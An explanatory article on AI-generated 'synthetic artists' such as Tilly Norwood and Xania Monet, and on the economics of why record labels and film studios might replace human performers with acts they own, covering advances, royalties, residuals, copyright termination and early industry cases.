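# Why record labels and studios might replace performers with AI-generated artists they own

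## What is a synthetic artist, and how do companies normally pay performers?

A synthetic artist is a singer or actor whose voice, face and performances come from AI and who matches no identifiable real person. Examples include Tilly Norwood, a screen actor that the London studio Particle6 made with AI tools, and Xania Monet, an R&B singer whose recordings come from the song generator Suno. Each has a persona, meaning the name, face, voice, style and story by which the public recognises an artist, but has no outside singer or actor behind it to negotiate a contract.

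Record labels and film studios ordinarily pay singers and actors, need their agreement to many new uses of their voice or face, and often have to renegotiate once a performer becomes a star. These negotiations take a good deal of money and effort, and a company that owned a synthetic artist would have nobody to negotiate with. Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, described Norwood as an "actor" who "does not need a trailer, residuals or a lunch break" (residuals are further payments to actors when a film or programme is shown again or streamed). Whether that is reason enough to replace human performers depends on how much they cost, as well as on audiences, copyright law and the unions.

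### Four kinds of act

Digital replicas, avatar acts and hologram shows can all look like synthetic artists to an audience. They differ in whose voice and face they present and in who performs.

| | Whose voice and face? | Who performs? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic artist | No identifiable person's | AI, while people prompt, choose and edit |
| Digital replica | A real performer's, living or dead | AI, sometimes with a stand-in supplying the movements |
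| Avatar act | An animated character's face, usually with a human's voice | A human, usually out of sight |
| Hologram show | Usually a famous performer's, sometimes a cartoon character's | Often nobody live: the audience watches a projection |

The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, makes much the same distinctions. Its 2024 bulletin for members, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica*, requires a synthetic performer to be "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer". A character voiced by a live performer does not qualify, and one designed to resemble an actual performer is a digital replica, subject to the replica rules. The union's 2026 contract with the studios uses the term in the same sense, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

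A hologram show is a way of staging a performance, so it can overlap with the other three. The promoter projects a figure onto a stage, and that figure may be a digital replica of a dead singer or an animated character voiced by a hidden person. Consent and payment depend on who the figure is and where its voice came from, not on the use of a projector.

A deepfake persona is either a digital replica used without the performer's consent or a synthetic artist passed off as a real human. The same software can make both deepfake personas and synthetic artists openly presented as artificial.

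Real cases can fall between a synthetic artist and an avatar act. Eline van der Velden, who founded Particle6 and created Norwood, told Priestley in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse* that there are two ways to get a performance out of the character. One is to write a prompt and hope for a good result. The other is performance capture, in which van der Velden acts the scene and the software lays Norwood's appearance over the acting. Norwood is an avatar act in those shots because a human is performing behind an artificial face. Norwood is a synthetic artist in the fullest sense only when the performance comes from a prompt.

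### How people make a synthetic artist

To create a synthetic singer, a user types lyrics and a description of a style into a song generator, which produces a recording with vocals and accompaniment. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) report in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that version 6 of Suno, from September 2026, also accepts sound, pictures and video as references, and lets users edit a song or work on the separate tracks of the mix.

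On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, described how its system would handle a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write the lyrics. The system then expands "1990s hip-hop" into more detailed cues about genre and style, and another model turns the lyrics and cues into sound. Suno's engineers chose not to teach that model any music theory, or even the difference between a voice and an instrument. They treat the song as a single sound wave, sampled 48,000 times a second.

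Developers who publish their designs often split the work in two. A planner, built like a language model, produces a sketch of the whole song, such as its melody, which keeps the song coherent from verse to chorus. A renderer then turns the sketch into audio and adds the acoustic detail. Many developers then tune the system on judgements of which songs are better, since listeners can recognise an unstable vocal or a dull tune more easily than an engineer can define one. Modrzejewski and colleagues list 25 song systems first released in 2025 or 2026, and found this tuning stage in 11 of them. One openly available system, ACE-Step 1.5, can produce up to ten minutes of music in less time than it takes to play.

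A song generator does not automatically create a singer, because the voice can change from one song to the next. Some systems accept a voice sample along with the lyrics, so that a maker can ask for the same voice again. The rest of the maker's work is choosing which results to keep. Simpson reports in *Xania is an extension of me* that Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet, writes the lyrics herself and then keeps prompting Suno until she is satisfied with the track.

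The first step in making a synthetic actor is designing a face. Van der Velden used publicly available tools and went through almost 2,000 versions before settling on Norwood's, then spent months more on the character's backstory, name and look. The next step is making the character move. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video research, covers systems that generate expressions and head movements from recorded speech, and others that make a still figure follow a sequence of body poses. In both cases the face, clothes and background have to stay consistent while the character moves, which gets harder the longer the video runs. *Gloria* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator a small set of "anchor" frames as a fixed reference, showing the character from different angles and with different expressions. This method produced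 videos of more than ten minutes in which the character remained recognisable.

Staff then do the ordinary production work of picking the usable takes, cutting them together, and deciding what the character would and would not do. Webb reports in *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood* that Particle6 employs a "head of character". A company with a synthetic artist therefore still pays writers, prompters and editors, whose faces the audience does not know.

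### How a label pays a singer

A singer who signs with a record label usually gets an advance, which is money up front, and a royalty, which is a percentage of what the label earns from the recordings. The label keeps the singer's royalties until they cover the advance, a process called recoupment. Unlike a loan, an advance carries no interest and the singer never has to repay it out of pocket, as the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers' *Recording Contract FAQ* explains, so the label bears the loss if the record flops.

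Suppose a label pays a singer a £100,000 advance against a royalty of 20%. Every £1 the recordings bring in adds 20p to the singer's account, so the advance is recouped once the label has received £500,000 (£100,000 ÷ 0.20). If the recordings bring in only £300,000, the singer's account reaches £60,000, which is £40,000 short, and the singer gets nothing beyond the advance. The label has received £300,000 and spent £100,000 plus the costs of recording and promotion, so it may well have made a profit even though the singer has not recouped.

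In a complaint about the British music market, An Artist Management Company (2022) objected that labels recover their money, including the cost of making the record, from the artist's one-sixth of the income rather than from the whole. In the example above, adding £50,000 of recording costs to the account would raise the singer's break-even point from £500,000 to £750,000.

The same company complained that the label still owns the record afterwards, in most cases for ever. The label owns the master recording, which is the original recording of a song, and collects income by licensing it to streaming services, film-makers and advertisers. The recordings made under the contract are the most valuable thing the label gets from it, but the label does not own the singer, who can take the same voice and fans to a competitor when the contract ends.

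The average royalty rate in major labels' deals with new artists rose from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021, according to the *Music and streaming final report executive summary* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Over the same years, artists gained more choice of deals and found it easier to release music without a label. But singers take home less than the headline rate suggests. AEPO-ARTIS (2022), a European association of performers' organisations, put the share in new deals at 15–25% of the label's receipts, before deductions for record producers and guest artists. After those deductions, it estimated, the featured artist gets about 8.4% of all the money allocated to a track. Singers with contracts from before the streaming age usually get less, because their average royalty is roughly 12.5% and they face more deductions.

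Most of that money now comes from streaming. Most streaming services use a pro-rata pool, which means they put the money for recordings into one pot and divide it according to each recording's share of all streams. A recording with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the pot, whether a person or an AI made it.

### Session singers and actors

A session singer has a much simpler deal. The producer pays a flat fee for the hours in the studio, and the singer usually gets no royalty and no claim on the master, however well the record sells. Union minimums for television give an idea of the fees. From July 2026, a soloist earns at least $1,391 for a four-hour off-camera session, and each member of a group of three to eight earns at least $735, according to the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) from the AMPTP, which bargains for the Hollywood studios.

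Actors in American film and television are paid partly like session singers and partly like signed recording artists. They get a wage for the work, then residuals if it continues to be shown. The minimum wage under the same contract is $1,283 a day or $4,456 a week, and a background actor, who fills out a crowd, gets at least $231 a day. These minimums rise by about 3% a year, to $1,402 a day for an actor by mid-2029. Stars negotiate far more, so the minimum is almost no use for estimating the cost of the cast in a film with a famous lead.

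Residuals depend on where and for how long a programme is shown, and the contract caps them. The ceiling for a prime-time network rerun of an hour-long programme will stay at $3,668 until 2030. Streaming residuals are a percentage of the actor's pay. Under the 2023 contract, which the present one replaced in July 2026, the residual for a programme's first year on an American subscription service was at least 29% of the pay that counted towards it, according to SAG-AFTRA. In that contract's last year, up to $4,562 could count for an hour-long, high-budget episode. An actor at that limit therefore got at least about $1,320 for the first year, with further payments if the service kept the episode up. This is not much money for one small part, but a studio with a large back catalogue owes residuals to many people for years.

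### The band that would not talk back

The wish for performers who make no demands is much older than AI. In 1965, American television producers hired four young men to play a pop group, the Monkees, in a comedy series that first aired the following year. Don Kirshner, a music publisher, supervised the songs, and the four had little say over the records released under their name. They came to want more control. Upworthy's *How the 1969 hit song ‘Sugar, Sugar’ became the ultimate burn* quotes an interview in which the drummer, Micky Dolenz, recalled a "palace revolt" led by the guitarist, Mike Nesmith, and Kirshner lost the job.

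Accounts differ on who fired Kirshner. According to MPR News' *50 years since The Archies were No. 1 with ‘Sugar, Sugar’* (2019), the band did. According to Delaware Liberal's blog post *Song of the Day 9/4*, the television producers fired him after he released a single without their approval. The blog's version is more likely, since the Monkees had been hired themselves and could not fire anyone, but their revolt was clearly part of the dispute.

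Kirshner's next band was the Archies, a group of comic-book teenagers in the cartoon *The Archie Show*, which began in the autumn of 1968. Kirshner used professional songwriters and session musicians who, according to Stereogum, were losing ground to the album-oriented rock of the late 1960s. Ron Dante sang as Archie. Toni Wine recalled in MPR News' *50 years later, The Archies' 'Sugar, Sugar' is still 'really sweet'* (2019) that she sang Betty in a lower voice and Veronica in a higher one. The records were credited only to the Archies. "Sugar, Sugar" spent four weeks at number one in 1969. It sold more than ten million copies, according to Kirshner's obituary in *The Washington Post*, cited by Upworthy.

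Dolenz has said that Kirshner first offered "Sugar, Sugar" to the Monkees, but the dates fit this poorly, because Kirshner had stopped working with them by early 1967 and the record appeared more than two years later. There is better evidence for his motive in using a cartoon group. According to MPR News, Kirshner said the group was more agreeable to work with than the Monkees because its members could never answer back.

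The Archies were an avatar act, so Kirshner still used singers but hid them from the public, which left them with no fans of their own to bargain with. However, Dante and Wine still had to come to the studio, and after such a big hit, listeners might well have noticed if Archie's voice had changed.

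## What would a company gain by owning the artist?

The biggest gain is the money that would otherwise go to the performer. A label that owned its singer would pay no royalty on a hit and lose no advance on a flop, and a studio would owe no wages or residuals. The company could also avoid renegotiation, illness and ageing, test new acts more cheaply and, in the United States, keep recordings that a human singer might reclaim after 35 years. Most of these other gains are smaller than they look, because labels already secure part of them by contract. Human performers also bring in money and attention that a company would have to replace.

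### What a singer's pay comes to

A few acts earn most of the money in music. Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Listeners do not treat two middling singers as a substitute for one they love, and it costs almost nothing to supply a recording to another million people. A singer whom listeners like slightly better can therefore serve a large part of the market and earn far more than the others. Between 2014 and 2020, the top 0.4% of artists in Britain had 63–65% of streams and the top 10% had 98%, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming* (2022).

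Labels cannot tell in advance who those few will be. The economist Richard Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, calls this the "nobody knows" property: the value of a creative work stays highly uncertain until the company has paid to make it and shown it to buyers. A label therefore pays many acts, expects most to fail, and relies on the hits to cover the losses.

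To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose a human singer has a 10% chance of a hit that brings the label $10m and a 90% chance of a flop that brings in $0.1m. The singer gets a $0.3m advance or 25% of the revenue, whichever is larger.

| | Hit (10% chance) | Flop (90% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10m | $0.1m | $1.09m |
| Singer's pay | $2.5m | $0.3m | $0.52m |
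| Left for the label's other costs and profit | $7.5m | −$0.2m | $0.57m |

The expected revenue is (0.10 × $10m) + (0.90 × $0.1m) = $1.09m. The singer's expected pay is (0.10 × $2.5m) + (0.90 × $0.3m) = $0.52m, which leaves the label $0.57m. If a synthetic artist had the same other costs, and generating the songs were free, the label would do equally well with expected revenue of $0.57m, about 52% of the human act's. That would require a hit just under 5% of the time, instead of 10%.

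Royalties on hits account for nearly half of the saving ($0.25m), and advances on flops account for the rest ($0.27m). A flop's 25% royalty would come to only $25,000, so the label never recoups most of the $0.3m advance.

Figures from real contracts suggest a smaller saving. In 2021 the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) paid new artists in Britain a mean advance of £153,200, roughly $210,000 at that year's exchange rate, for a deal covering more than one track. If the example uses that advance and the average royalty of 23.3%, the singer's expected pay falls to $0.42m, and an owned act would need about 61% of the human act's revenue.

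The labels' spending leads to a similar estimate. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the majors' British artists earned 26.3% of the streaming income from their recordings in 2021, before recoupment. That year the labels also spent about 10% of their revenue on A&R (finding and developing artists), beyond what they recovered from royalties. Without that combined 36%, an owned act would need to bring in only about 64% as much revenue as a human artist to leave the label equally well off. This estimate is rough because the percentages are shares of different totals, and because A&R spending includes recording and video costs, some of which the label would still have with a synthetic artist.

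The authority's worked example implies a much smaller saving. It assumes a £50,000 advance, a 25% royalty and about £16,000 of recording costs. Over ten years, a singer with a million streams a month gets 19% of the streaming revenue. A singer with half as many streams never recoups, but still gets 24% because the advance is large compared with the earnings. A company that replaced either singer would save that share, so the owned act would need to bring in 76–81% of the singer's revenue for the company to do as well. The less successful singer earns back about 85% of the advance, whereas the flop in the illustrative example earns back only 8%. The gain from owning the artist therefore depends heavily on how much labels lose in unrecouped advances.

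The 10% chance of a hit is the hardest assumption to check, and it looks generous. At British rates in 2021, $10m of label revenue would require nearly two billion streams. That year, 21,882 of the majors' British artists earned something from streaming in Britain. The biggest 387 earned £38.6m of the £47.2m total, or 82%, but averaged only about £100,000 each. These figures exclude streaming income from other countries, which the majors estimated was over half of their British artists' total.

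Ownership becomes proportionally more attractive when a hit is less likely, because the label loses the advance more often. If the chance of a hit were 5%, the singer's expected pay would be $0.41m out of about $0.6m of revenue, and an owned act would need only 31% of the human act's revenue to leave the label as well off. But a label that expected such poor odds would probably offer a smaller advance or not sign the singer at all.

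Even a modest shift towards owned acts could noticeably raise profits. The majors' British recording businesses had operating margins of 10–20% in most years from 2017 to 2021. If a label paid its artists a 26% royalty, and replaced those who brought in a tenth of its income with owned acts that earned just as much, its margin would rise by 2.6 percentage points.

### Bargaining after a hit

Before a singer has released anything, a label can choose among thousands of others. After a hit, the label has spent its marketing money on that singer and needs them for the next record, so the singer can ask for more. A contract may stop the singer from joining another label, but it cannot easily stop them from delaying an album, recording it half-heartedly or avoiding interviews. Economists call this hold-up, the power of one party to demand better terms once the other has invested in the relationship.

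Caves argues that artists are unusually hard to bind by contract because they care about how the work is done as well as what it pays, and because nobody can write down every artistic decision in advance. The Hollywood studios of the 1920s to 1940s still came close to owning their actors. A studio chose an actor's roles and could hold the actor for up to seven years, and every six months it could either renew the contract with a raise or drop the actor. Yet if an actor became a star, studios apparently often renegotiated the actor's pay before the contract ran out. They had nearly every legal right they could want but still needed the star's cooperation, which a company that owned a synthetic actor would not need.

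Record labels use options too. In 2021, the average deal between a major label in Britain and a new artist committed the artist to at least three recording periods, each typically for an album, and the label usually decided whether to go on to the next. The average was 3.8 periods in 2012, so commitments have become shorter.

Hold-up seems to have a modest effect on royalty rates. The majors' biggest British artists had an average rate of 27.0% in 2021, compared with 23.3% in deals with new artists. In the illustrative example, raising the royalty on hits from 25% to 27% would lower an owned act's break-even point only from 52% to about 50%, while raising it to 35% would lower the break-even point to 43%. However, stars can also ask for things that royalty rates don't include, such as a new advance or the return of their masters.

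A label that made its own artist would never have to give up the recordings, as labels now often agree to do even for new artists without hits. Labels kept the copyright for ever in 66.0% of new multi-track deals in 2012, but in only 26.4% in 2021. The Competition and Markets Authority estimated that labels in the 2021 deals would keep the recordings for an average of 30 years after the initial contract expired. Keeping them permanently is probably worth more to a label than saving a couple of percentage points on the royalty.

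Ownership would also give labels a stronger reason to promote a hit. As Caves points out, a company that pays for promotion but shares the extra revenue will promote too little. With a 25% royalty, a label keeps 75 cents of each additional dollar, so $1 of marketing has to bring in $1.33 to break even. If the label owned the act, $1 would be enough. The gain is probably small, though, because the label keeps all the revenue until the singer's royalties have repaid its advances, and it also recovers some promotion costs from those royalties.

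A company that owns a synthetic artist can still face hold-up from the people and suppliers it relies on. A label that wanted more songs like Xania Monet's would need Telisha Jones or a convincing imitator. A company that relied on an outside song generator to reproduce a voice could also be in trouble if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the model. To avoid both problems, the company would have to employ the creative staff and control the software itself, which adds to its costs.

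### More acts and more songs

Owned acts are cheaper to try out. In the illustrative example, a human singer with only a 1% chance of a hit would bring in $0.20m on average and cost $0.32m in pay. The label would turn the singer down because it would lose about $0.12m before spending anything on promotion. A synthetic artist with the same odds would need no pay, so the full $0.20m would go towards the label's other costs. A label could therefore launch several personas, keep those that attracted listeners, and drop the rest without having paid any advances. Xicoia, the division of Particle6 that makes Tilly Norwood, plans more than 40 characters, according to Comics Beat's *SAG-AFTRA firmly states AI can’t replace human performers* (2025).

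But aspiring singers already pay for many of the labels' trials. Caves describes a chronic surplus of would-be artists, who pay for their own training and accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they want to do the work. They can also release songs at little or no cost and build a following on social media before any label signs them. In a sample month in 2020, 424,073 artists appeared in British streaming data, and only 1,723 (0.4%) had a million streams or more. A label can wait to see which singers attract an audience. If it launched its own personas instead, it would pay for all the failures, although it would avoid the higher price that a singer with a proven following can demand.

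A synthetic singer could also release an album every day, but this is worth little for an act with fans. A recording can already reach any number of listeners at almost no extra cost, which was part of Rosen's explanation of superstars. The limit is people's listening time, and Spotify was receiving about 60,000 tracks a day by 2021. Unlimited output is more useful for background music, where people want hours of similar tracks and may not care who plays them.

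Competition could take away much of the gain. If one label can make a persona cheaply, so can its rivals and anyone at home with a song generator. Caves notes that in book publishing, only the author's unique manuscript can earn much more than it costs, because publishers all offer rather similar services. By the same reasoning, labels would keep the royalties they save only if their personas were hard to imitate. Otherwise they would probably spend much of the money competing for attention. Copyright may not stop imitators, because it may not cover recordings made wholly by AI.

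### A performer who is always available

Eline van der Velden, Norwood's creator, has predicted "stars who never tire, never age". For film producers, Pierrepont lists savings on scheduling conflicts, travel to locations, and insurance problems caused by illness or injury. These costs can be serious because a film needs many people in the same place at the same time. Caves explains that actors with many other offers may insist on "play-or-pay" contracts, which require the producer to pay them for the agreed dates even if the film is postponed or cancelled. A producer does not have to give a synthetic actor this guarantee and can use it in two films made in the same week.

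The company could also earn money by lending the artist to other companies. When the old Hollywood studios lent an actor to a competitor for one picture, they charged a premium on top of the actor's fee and kept it. The owner of a popular synthetic actor could lend the character to several producers at once.

Ageing matters less in music because the recordings stay the same. Older music made up 86% of British streams in 2021, so a label can keep earning from a singer who has retired or died. Illness may delay a singer's next album or tour, but the label still earns from existing recordings.

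A synthetic artist has no private life to cause a scandal, but the public may still object to the company behind it. For now, replacing a human lead would remove a small risk of misconduct but almost certainly cause controversy. After van der Velden said in September 2025 that talent agents might represent Norwood, SAG-AFTRA complained that the software had learned from countless actors' work without permission or payment. The actor Melissa Barrera said she hoped the clients of any agent who signed Norwood would leave. Pierrepont lists boycotts, union disputes and damage to a studio's reputation among the risks.

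### The right to take recordings back

American law lets authors reclaim copyrights they sold early in their careers. If an author has transferred a copyright since the start of 1978, the author or certain heirs can end the transfer after 35 years, or in some cases up to 40. They can give the required notice as early as 25 years after the deal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203*. A label cannot avoid this with a contract clause, because authors cannot waive the right in advance or sign it away, according to the legislative notes in Counsel Stack's *17 U.S.C. Chapter 2*.

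The right does not apply to a "work made for hire", for which the law treats the employer or commissioning company as the author. A work qualifies if an employee makes it as part of the job. A commissioned work can also qualify if the parties agree in writing and it belongs to a category listed in the law, but sound recordings are not a listed category. Most singers are not employees in the ordinary sense, so singers and labels have fought over who counts as the author.

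The courts have not settled whether artists' recordings are works made for hire. John Waite and other recording artists sued Universal for continuing to use their recordings after they sent termination notices. In 2020 the court declined, early in the case, to hold that the recordings were works made for hire, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Waite v. Universal Music Group* (2020). When the rap duo Salt-N-Pepa brought a similar case in 2025, Universal replied that their recordings were works made for hire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Salt-N-Pepa’s Copyright-Clawback Row With Universal Is Dismissed*.

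The judge dismissed the duo's case on 8 January 2026 for a different reason: they had never owned the copyrights, so they had none to reclaim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Salt-N-Pepa lawsuit against Universal Music Group over ownership of master recordings dismissed* (2026). The right to reclaim copyrights covers only transfers that the author made, as Loeb & Loeb's *James v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026) explains. The duo appealed, and Universal filed its brief in May 2026. According to Abdullahi's *Salt-N-Pepa Suit May Shake Up Music Copyright Issue* (2026), the question is whether the right covers older deals made through producers' companies. The answer could affect many singers of that period.

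Labels and publishers may lose foreign income as well as American income, because a federal appeals court has held that an author who ends a worldwide transfer under American law can also recover the foreign rights. Major music publishers appealed to the Supreme Court, but four justices sat out, leaving too few to hear the case, according to Law360's *4 Justices Sit Out Appeal, Leaving Copyright Ruling Intact*. The ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether it is correct.

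With a synthetic artist, a company could largely avoid the risk of creators reclaiming their copyrights by having its own employees write, prompt and edit the songs. The company would own any copyright in their work from the start, so there would be no transfer to end. If it bought songs from freelancers instead, they might be able to reclaim their share after 35 years.

This is a weak reason to replace a new singer, though, because the benefit is so distant. The majors used an average cost of capital of 9% a year, according to the Competition and Markets Authority. At that rate, $1 due in 35 years is worth about 5 cents today. If American deals resemble recent British ones, many labels will have to return the recordings around then anyway. The right matters much more to companies that own hits from the late 1980s and early 1990s, which are now reaching 35 years, but a synthetic artist cannot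 help with those.

### A film's cast budget

Film studios have less to gain in proportion, because the cast is only one of many large costs. Suppose, again for illustration, that a film costs $20m to make, including $3m for the star and $1m for the rest of the cast, and that the studio expects $40m in revenue. Replacing the whole cast would save $4m, or 10% of that revenue, so the studio would be worse off if revenue fell by more than 10%. If it replaced only the star, it would be worse off if revenue fell by more than 7.5%.

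Leading actors may also get a share of a film's revenue or profits. In this example, a 5% share of the revenue would add $2m to the star's pay, and a film with no human cast would then have to earn only 85% as much. But studios agree to such terms because they expect the star to sell tickets, so films would probably lose the most revenue without these actors.

Background and supporting actors bring in fewer viewers, and Pierrepont suggests that replacing some of them could appeal to makers of low-budget films, advertisements and short videos. The saving on a crowd scene is small, since fifty background actors working for ten days at the union minimum of $231 a day would cost $115,500, about 0.6% of the $20m budget. The producer would also have to notify the union and bargain with it before using synthetic actors.

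AI could cut a film's costs whether or not the studio owns its actors. Pierrepont reports that producers can now generate establishing shots and cutaways very cheaply, so they need fewer days of shooting. A film with a human cast can save money in the same way, so the saving should not count as a gain from replacing actors.

### What the company would still have to pay for

The examples so far assume that a synthetic artist costs no more to run and promote than a human one. In the music example, every extra $100,000 spent on an owned act raises its break-even point by about nine percentage points. If the owned act cost $200,000 more than the human act, it would need 71% of the human act's revenue to break even, instead of 52%. If it cost $520,000 more, the label would gain nothing by owning it.

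Generating the songs is unlikely to be the main expense. The company would still have to pay its creative staff and for all the marketing a human singer needs, to make the public notice an artist with no friends, home town or previous audience. The major labels spent £95m on marketing in Britain in 2021, about 7% of their revenue, down from 14% in 2012. The share fell partly because online advertising costs much less than television, according to the record industry's trade body.

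Human singers do a lot of their own promotion by touring, giving interviews and posting on social media, and fans who like them personally may stay loyal through a weak album. Caves describes the arrangement between a pop group and its label as a kind of joint venture to build a career, in which both sides invest for the long run. If the label owned the act, it would have to make the whole investment.

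Concert audiences also help to keep singers available to labels, by paying much of the cost of keeping them in the business between records. Musicians in a survey for Britain's Intellectual Property Office earned more from live performance than from anything else before the pandemic, while streaming supplied only 6% of their music income on average. Some labels have "360 deals", which give them a cut of everything the singer earns, including from concerts. A label with such a deal would lose that cut by replacing the singer, unless people were willing to pay to see a synthetic artist on stage. If the cut were worth $0.2m, the owned act in the example would again need 71% of the human act's recording revenue.

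### Perfect Fit Content

These costs matter least for background music, which Spotify has already used to save on royalties, the journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* in December 2024. Its programme, called Perfect Fit Content, obtained cheap tracks for mood playlists such as Deep Focus, Cocktail Jazz and Bossa Nova Dinner, according to Pelly. Spotify introduced the programme to its playlist editors in 2017 and worked with a group of production companies, according to Exclaim!'s *Spotify Is Filling Playlists with Ghost Artists, New Report Claims*. Human musicians made the tracks, many of which appeared under invented names. Pelly alleged that Spotify pushed editors to use more of this music.

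Accounts differ on how the musicians were paid. MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs* says that they received a flat fee, which let Spotify avoid most of the royalties on those streams. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) says that the tracks earned royalties at a lower rate. Both could be true if a production company paid the musician a flat fee and then licensed the track to Spotify at a discount. Either way, Spotify would pay less when a listener heard one of these tracks instead of an ordinary recording. MIDiA Research adds that the programme would make Spotify less dependent on the big labels, whose music every major streaming service needs.

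Spotify replied that its editors choose music that "positively resonates" with listeners. It said rightsholders license all the music, terms vary, and no agreement guarantees a place on a playlist. It also said that it does not tell artists what names to use, and that listening to music from these partners had "remained consistent, and low, over the past decade". In the statement, which MIDiA Research printed in full, Spotify did not deny that some of the music costs it less.

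Other evidence supports the claim that many of the names are invented. *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming* (Smithee, 2025) examined 100 tracks from the Spotify playlist Peaceful Retreat. The artists credited on 85 of them had no biography, links or other sign of existence outside streaming services, and only five could be traced to a real person who took credit for the music. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* found that one composer, Johan Röhr, had released about 2,700 pieces under nearly 650 names. They had more than 15 billion streams, more than Abba's music had.

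Röhr's 15 billion streams are consistent with Spotify's statement that such listening is low. Spotify had between 80 and 90 billion streams in Britain alone in 2021, so 15 billion over several years and many countries is a small share of its total. It is still a very large number for a composer whom hardly any of the listeners could name.

If Pelly's account is right, a large music company has already chosen cheaper recordings where it expected listeners not to mind. But it used human musicians, buying their work cheaply and giving them invented names. For this kind of music, AI would save only the fee or reduced royalty that such companies still pay, which is much less than a label would save by replacing a star.

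## Have labels and studios begun to replace performers?

A few small companies have started, but the major labels and the Hollywood studios have mostly used AI in other ways. Independent labels and start-ups have launched singers with AI-generated voices, although people still write most of the lyrics. The major labels have sued AI companies, licensed music to them and invested in one. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, has not yet appeared in a feature film.

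### Capitol's artificial rapper

In August 2022, Capitol, a major label owned by Universal, gave a record deal to an artificial performer. FN Meka was an animated rapper with more than 10 million TikTok followers, created by a company called Factory New. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote at the time that Factory New's software analysed well-known songs in a genre, then recommended chords, a melody, a tempo and a subject for the lyrics. A human still had to perform the resulting song. The first single under the deal, "Florida Water", also featured the rapper Gunna and a video-game streamer, and had two human producers.

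FN Meka was an avatar act with some help from AI in the writing. Capitol still had to deal with a rapper, a guest star and producers, as well as Factory New, which had developed the character.

Capitol dropped FN Meka later that month. Critics, including the activist group Industry Blackout, called the character a caricature of Black people, and Capitol apologised for signing it. The rapper Kyle the Hooligan then said he had voiced some of the earlier songs and that Factory New had promised him a share of the business but never paid him.

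### Xania Monet's record deal

By 2025, software could sing well enough to do without a human vocalist. That year Hallwood Media, an independent music company, signed Xania Monet, an AI singer that Telisha Jones creates with Suno. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*, citing *Billboard*, values the deal at $3m, but that may have been the highest offer in the bidding rather than what Hallwood agreed to pay.

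Either way, Hallwood seems to have saved little or nothing up front by signing an act without a human singer. The major labels' average advance to a new artist in Britain was about $210,000 in 2021, and even half of the reported $3m would be around seven times as much. The comparison is rough, because Monet already had songs on the American charts and most new artists do not. Anyone can subscribe to Suno, but Jones had the lyrics and a persona with an audience to bargain with, much as a singer has a voice.

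Nobody gets paid for singing as Xania Monet. A session singer would have earned a fee for recording Jones's songs, and an established artist who bought them would have earned a royalty. But Jones, a 31-year-old designer from Mississippi, might never have released any music without Suno, so it's hard to say whether the act took work from a singer. It may also create some work, since her manager, Romel Murphy, said that future projects would involve human producers.

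The deal leaves open how much Hallwood could own. A label can buy the master recordings outright, license them for some years, or only distribute them for a fee, and $3m would buy very different rights in each case. Copyright law may also limit which rights can be bought.

Murphy has since set up a label, dai + drm (pronounced "daydream"), as a joint venture with Create Music Group, a distributor valued at $1bn. The label's roster includes two AI acts, Solomon Ray and Nova Sole, and three human ones, according to Wieduwilt's *Xania Monet's manager just signed a multi-million-dollar deal*. Songwriters keep a stake in both the master recordings and the publishing rights, which cover the words and tune.

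This is nearly the reverse of a company owning its artist. Usually, a songwriter offers a song to a singer, and the singer and label share the income from the recording. Murphy's songwriters instead use an AI persona as the performer and keep part of the singer's share. The label gets the rest of that share, but the songwriter can still ask for more after a hit.

Wieduwilt estimates that developing a human pop star costs $500,000 to $2m before the singer breaks through, whereas an AI artist costs a Suno subscription and some marketing. He gives no source for the figures, and the comparison is misleading because a new persona needs as much marketing as a new singer.

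### TaTa and Lynn

Two other companies have come closer to owning the artist. The American producer Timbaland founded Stage Zero with film producer Rocky Mudaliar and AI music adviser Zayd Portillo to launch a synthetic singer named TaTa. Timbaland has presented TaTa as the first artist in a new genre, "A-Pop", named by analogy with K-pop.

Stage Zero's production process still starts with people. According to 李 (2026), in *首位“纯血”AI艺人诞生，虚拟偶像迎来分水岭？*, a Chinese-language article on virtual pop idols, the team uploads a demo to Suno, which alters the sounds and voices and can suggest a style. The team then combines the result with lyrics by human writers. One of these sessions produced TaTa's voice by chance, and Timbaland liked it enough to build a singer around it.

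Stage Zero has no singer to pay or argue with, but it depends on Suno for the voice. Timbaland is a strategic adviser to Suno and Portillo also advises it, which may make that dependence less risky. Hallwood, whose artist's voice also comes from Suno, has taken a similar precaution, since according to Wieduwilt it has invested in the company.

Lynn is perhaps the clearest example of an AI singer owned by a label. The London label Cheerful Music developed her in its "AI Artist Program", which trains artificial vocalists on recordings of many voices. Human songwriters write all the songs. The label says her single "RED" has had more than 210 million views on short-video platforms, and it plans at least two more characters: Yan, a fashion-conscious singer, and PeanutsJack, for families. These details come from ArtistDirect's *Cheerful Music Demonstrates Human-First AI Strategy at AI Summit Londons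 10th Anniversary* (2026), which reads like a press release.

The figure of 210 million is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts views of short videos rather than streams of the song, and a video may be popular for reasons that have little to do with the singer. Cheerful Music's accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Facebook had about 300,000 followers in total, so most viewers had not followed the label there, although many may have used other platforms.

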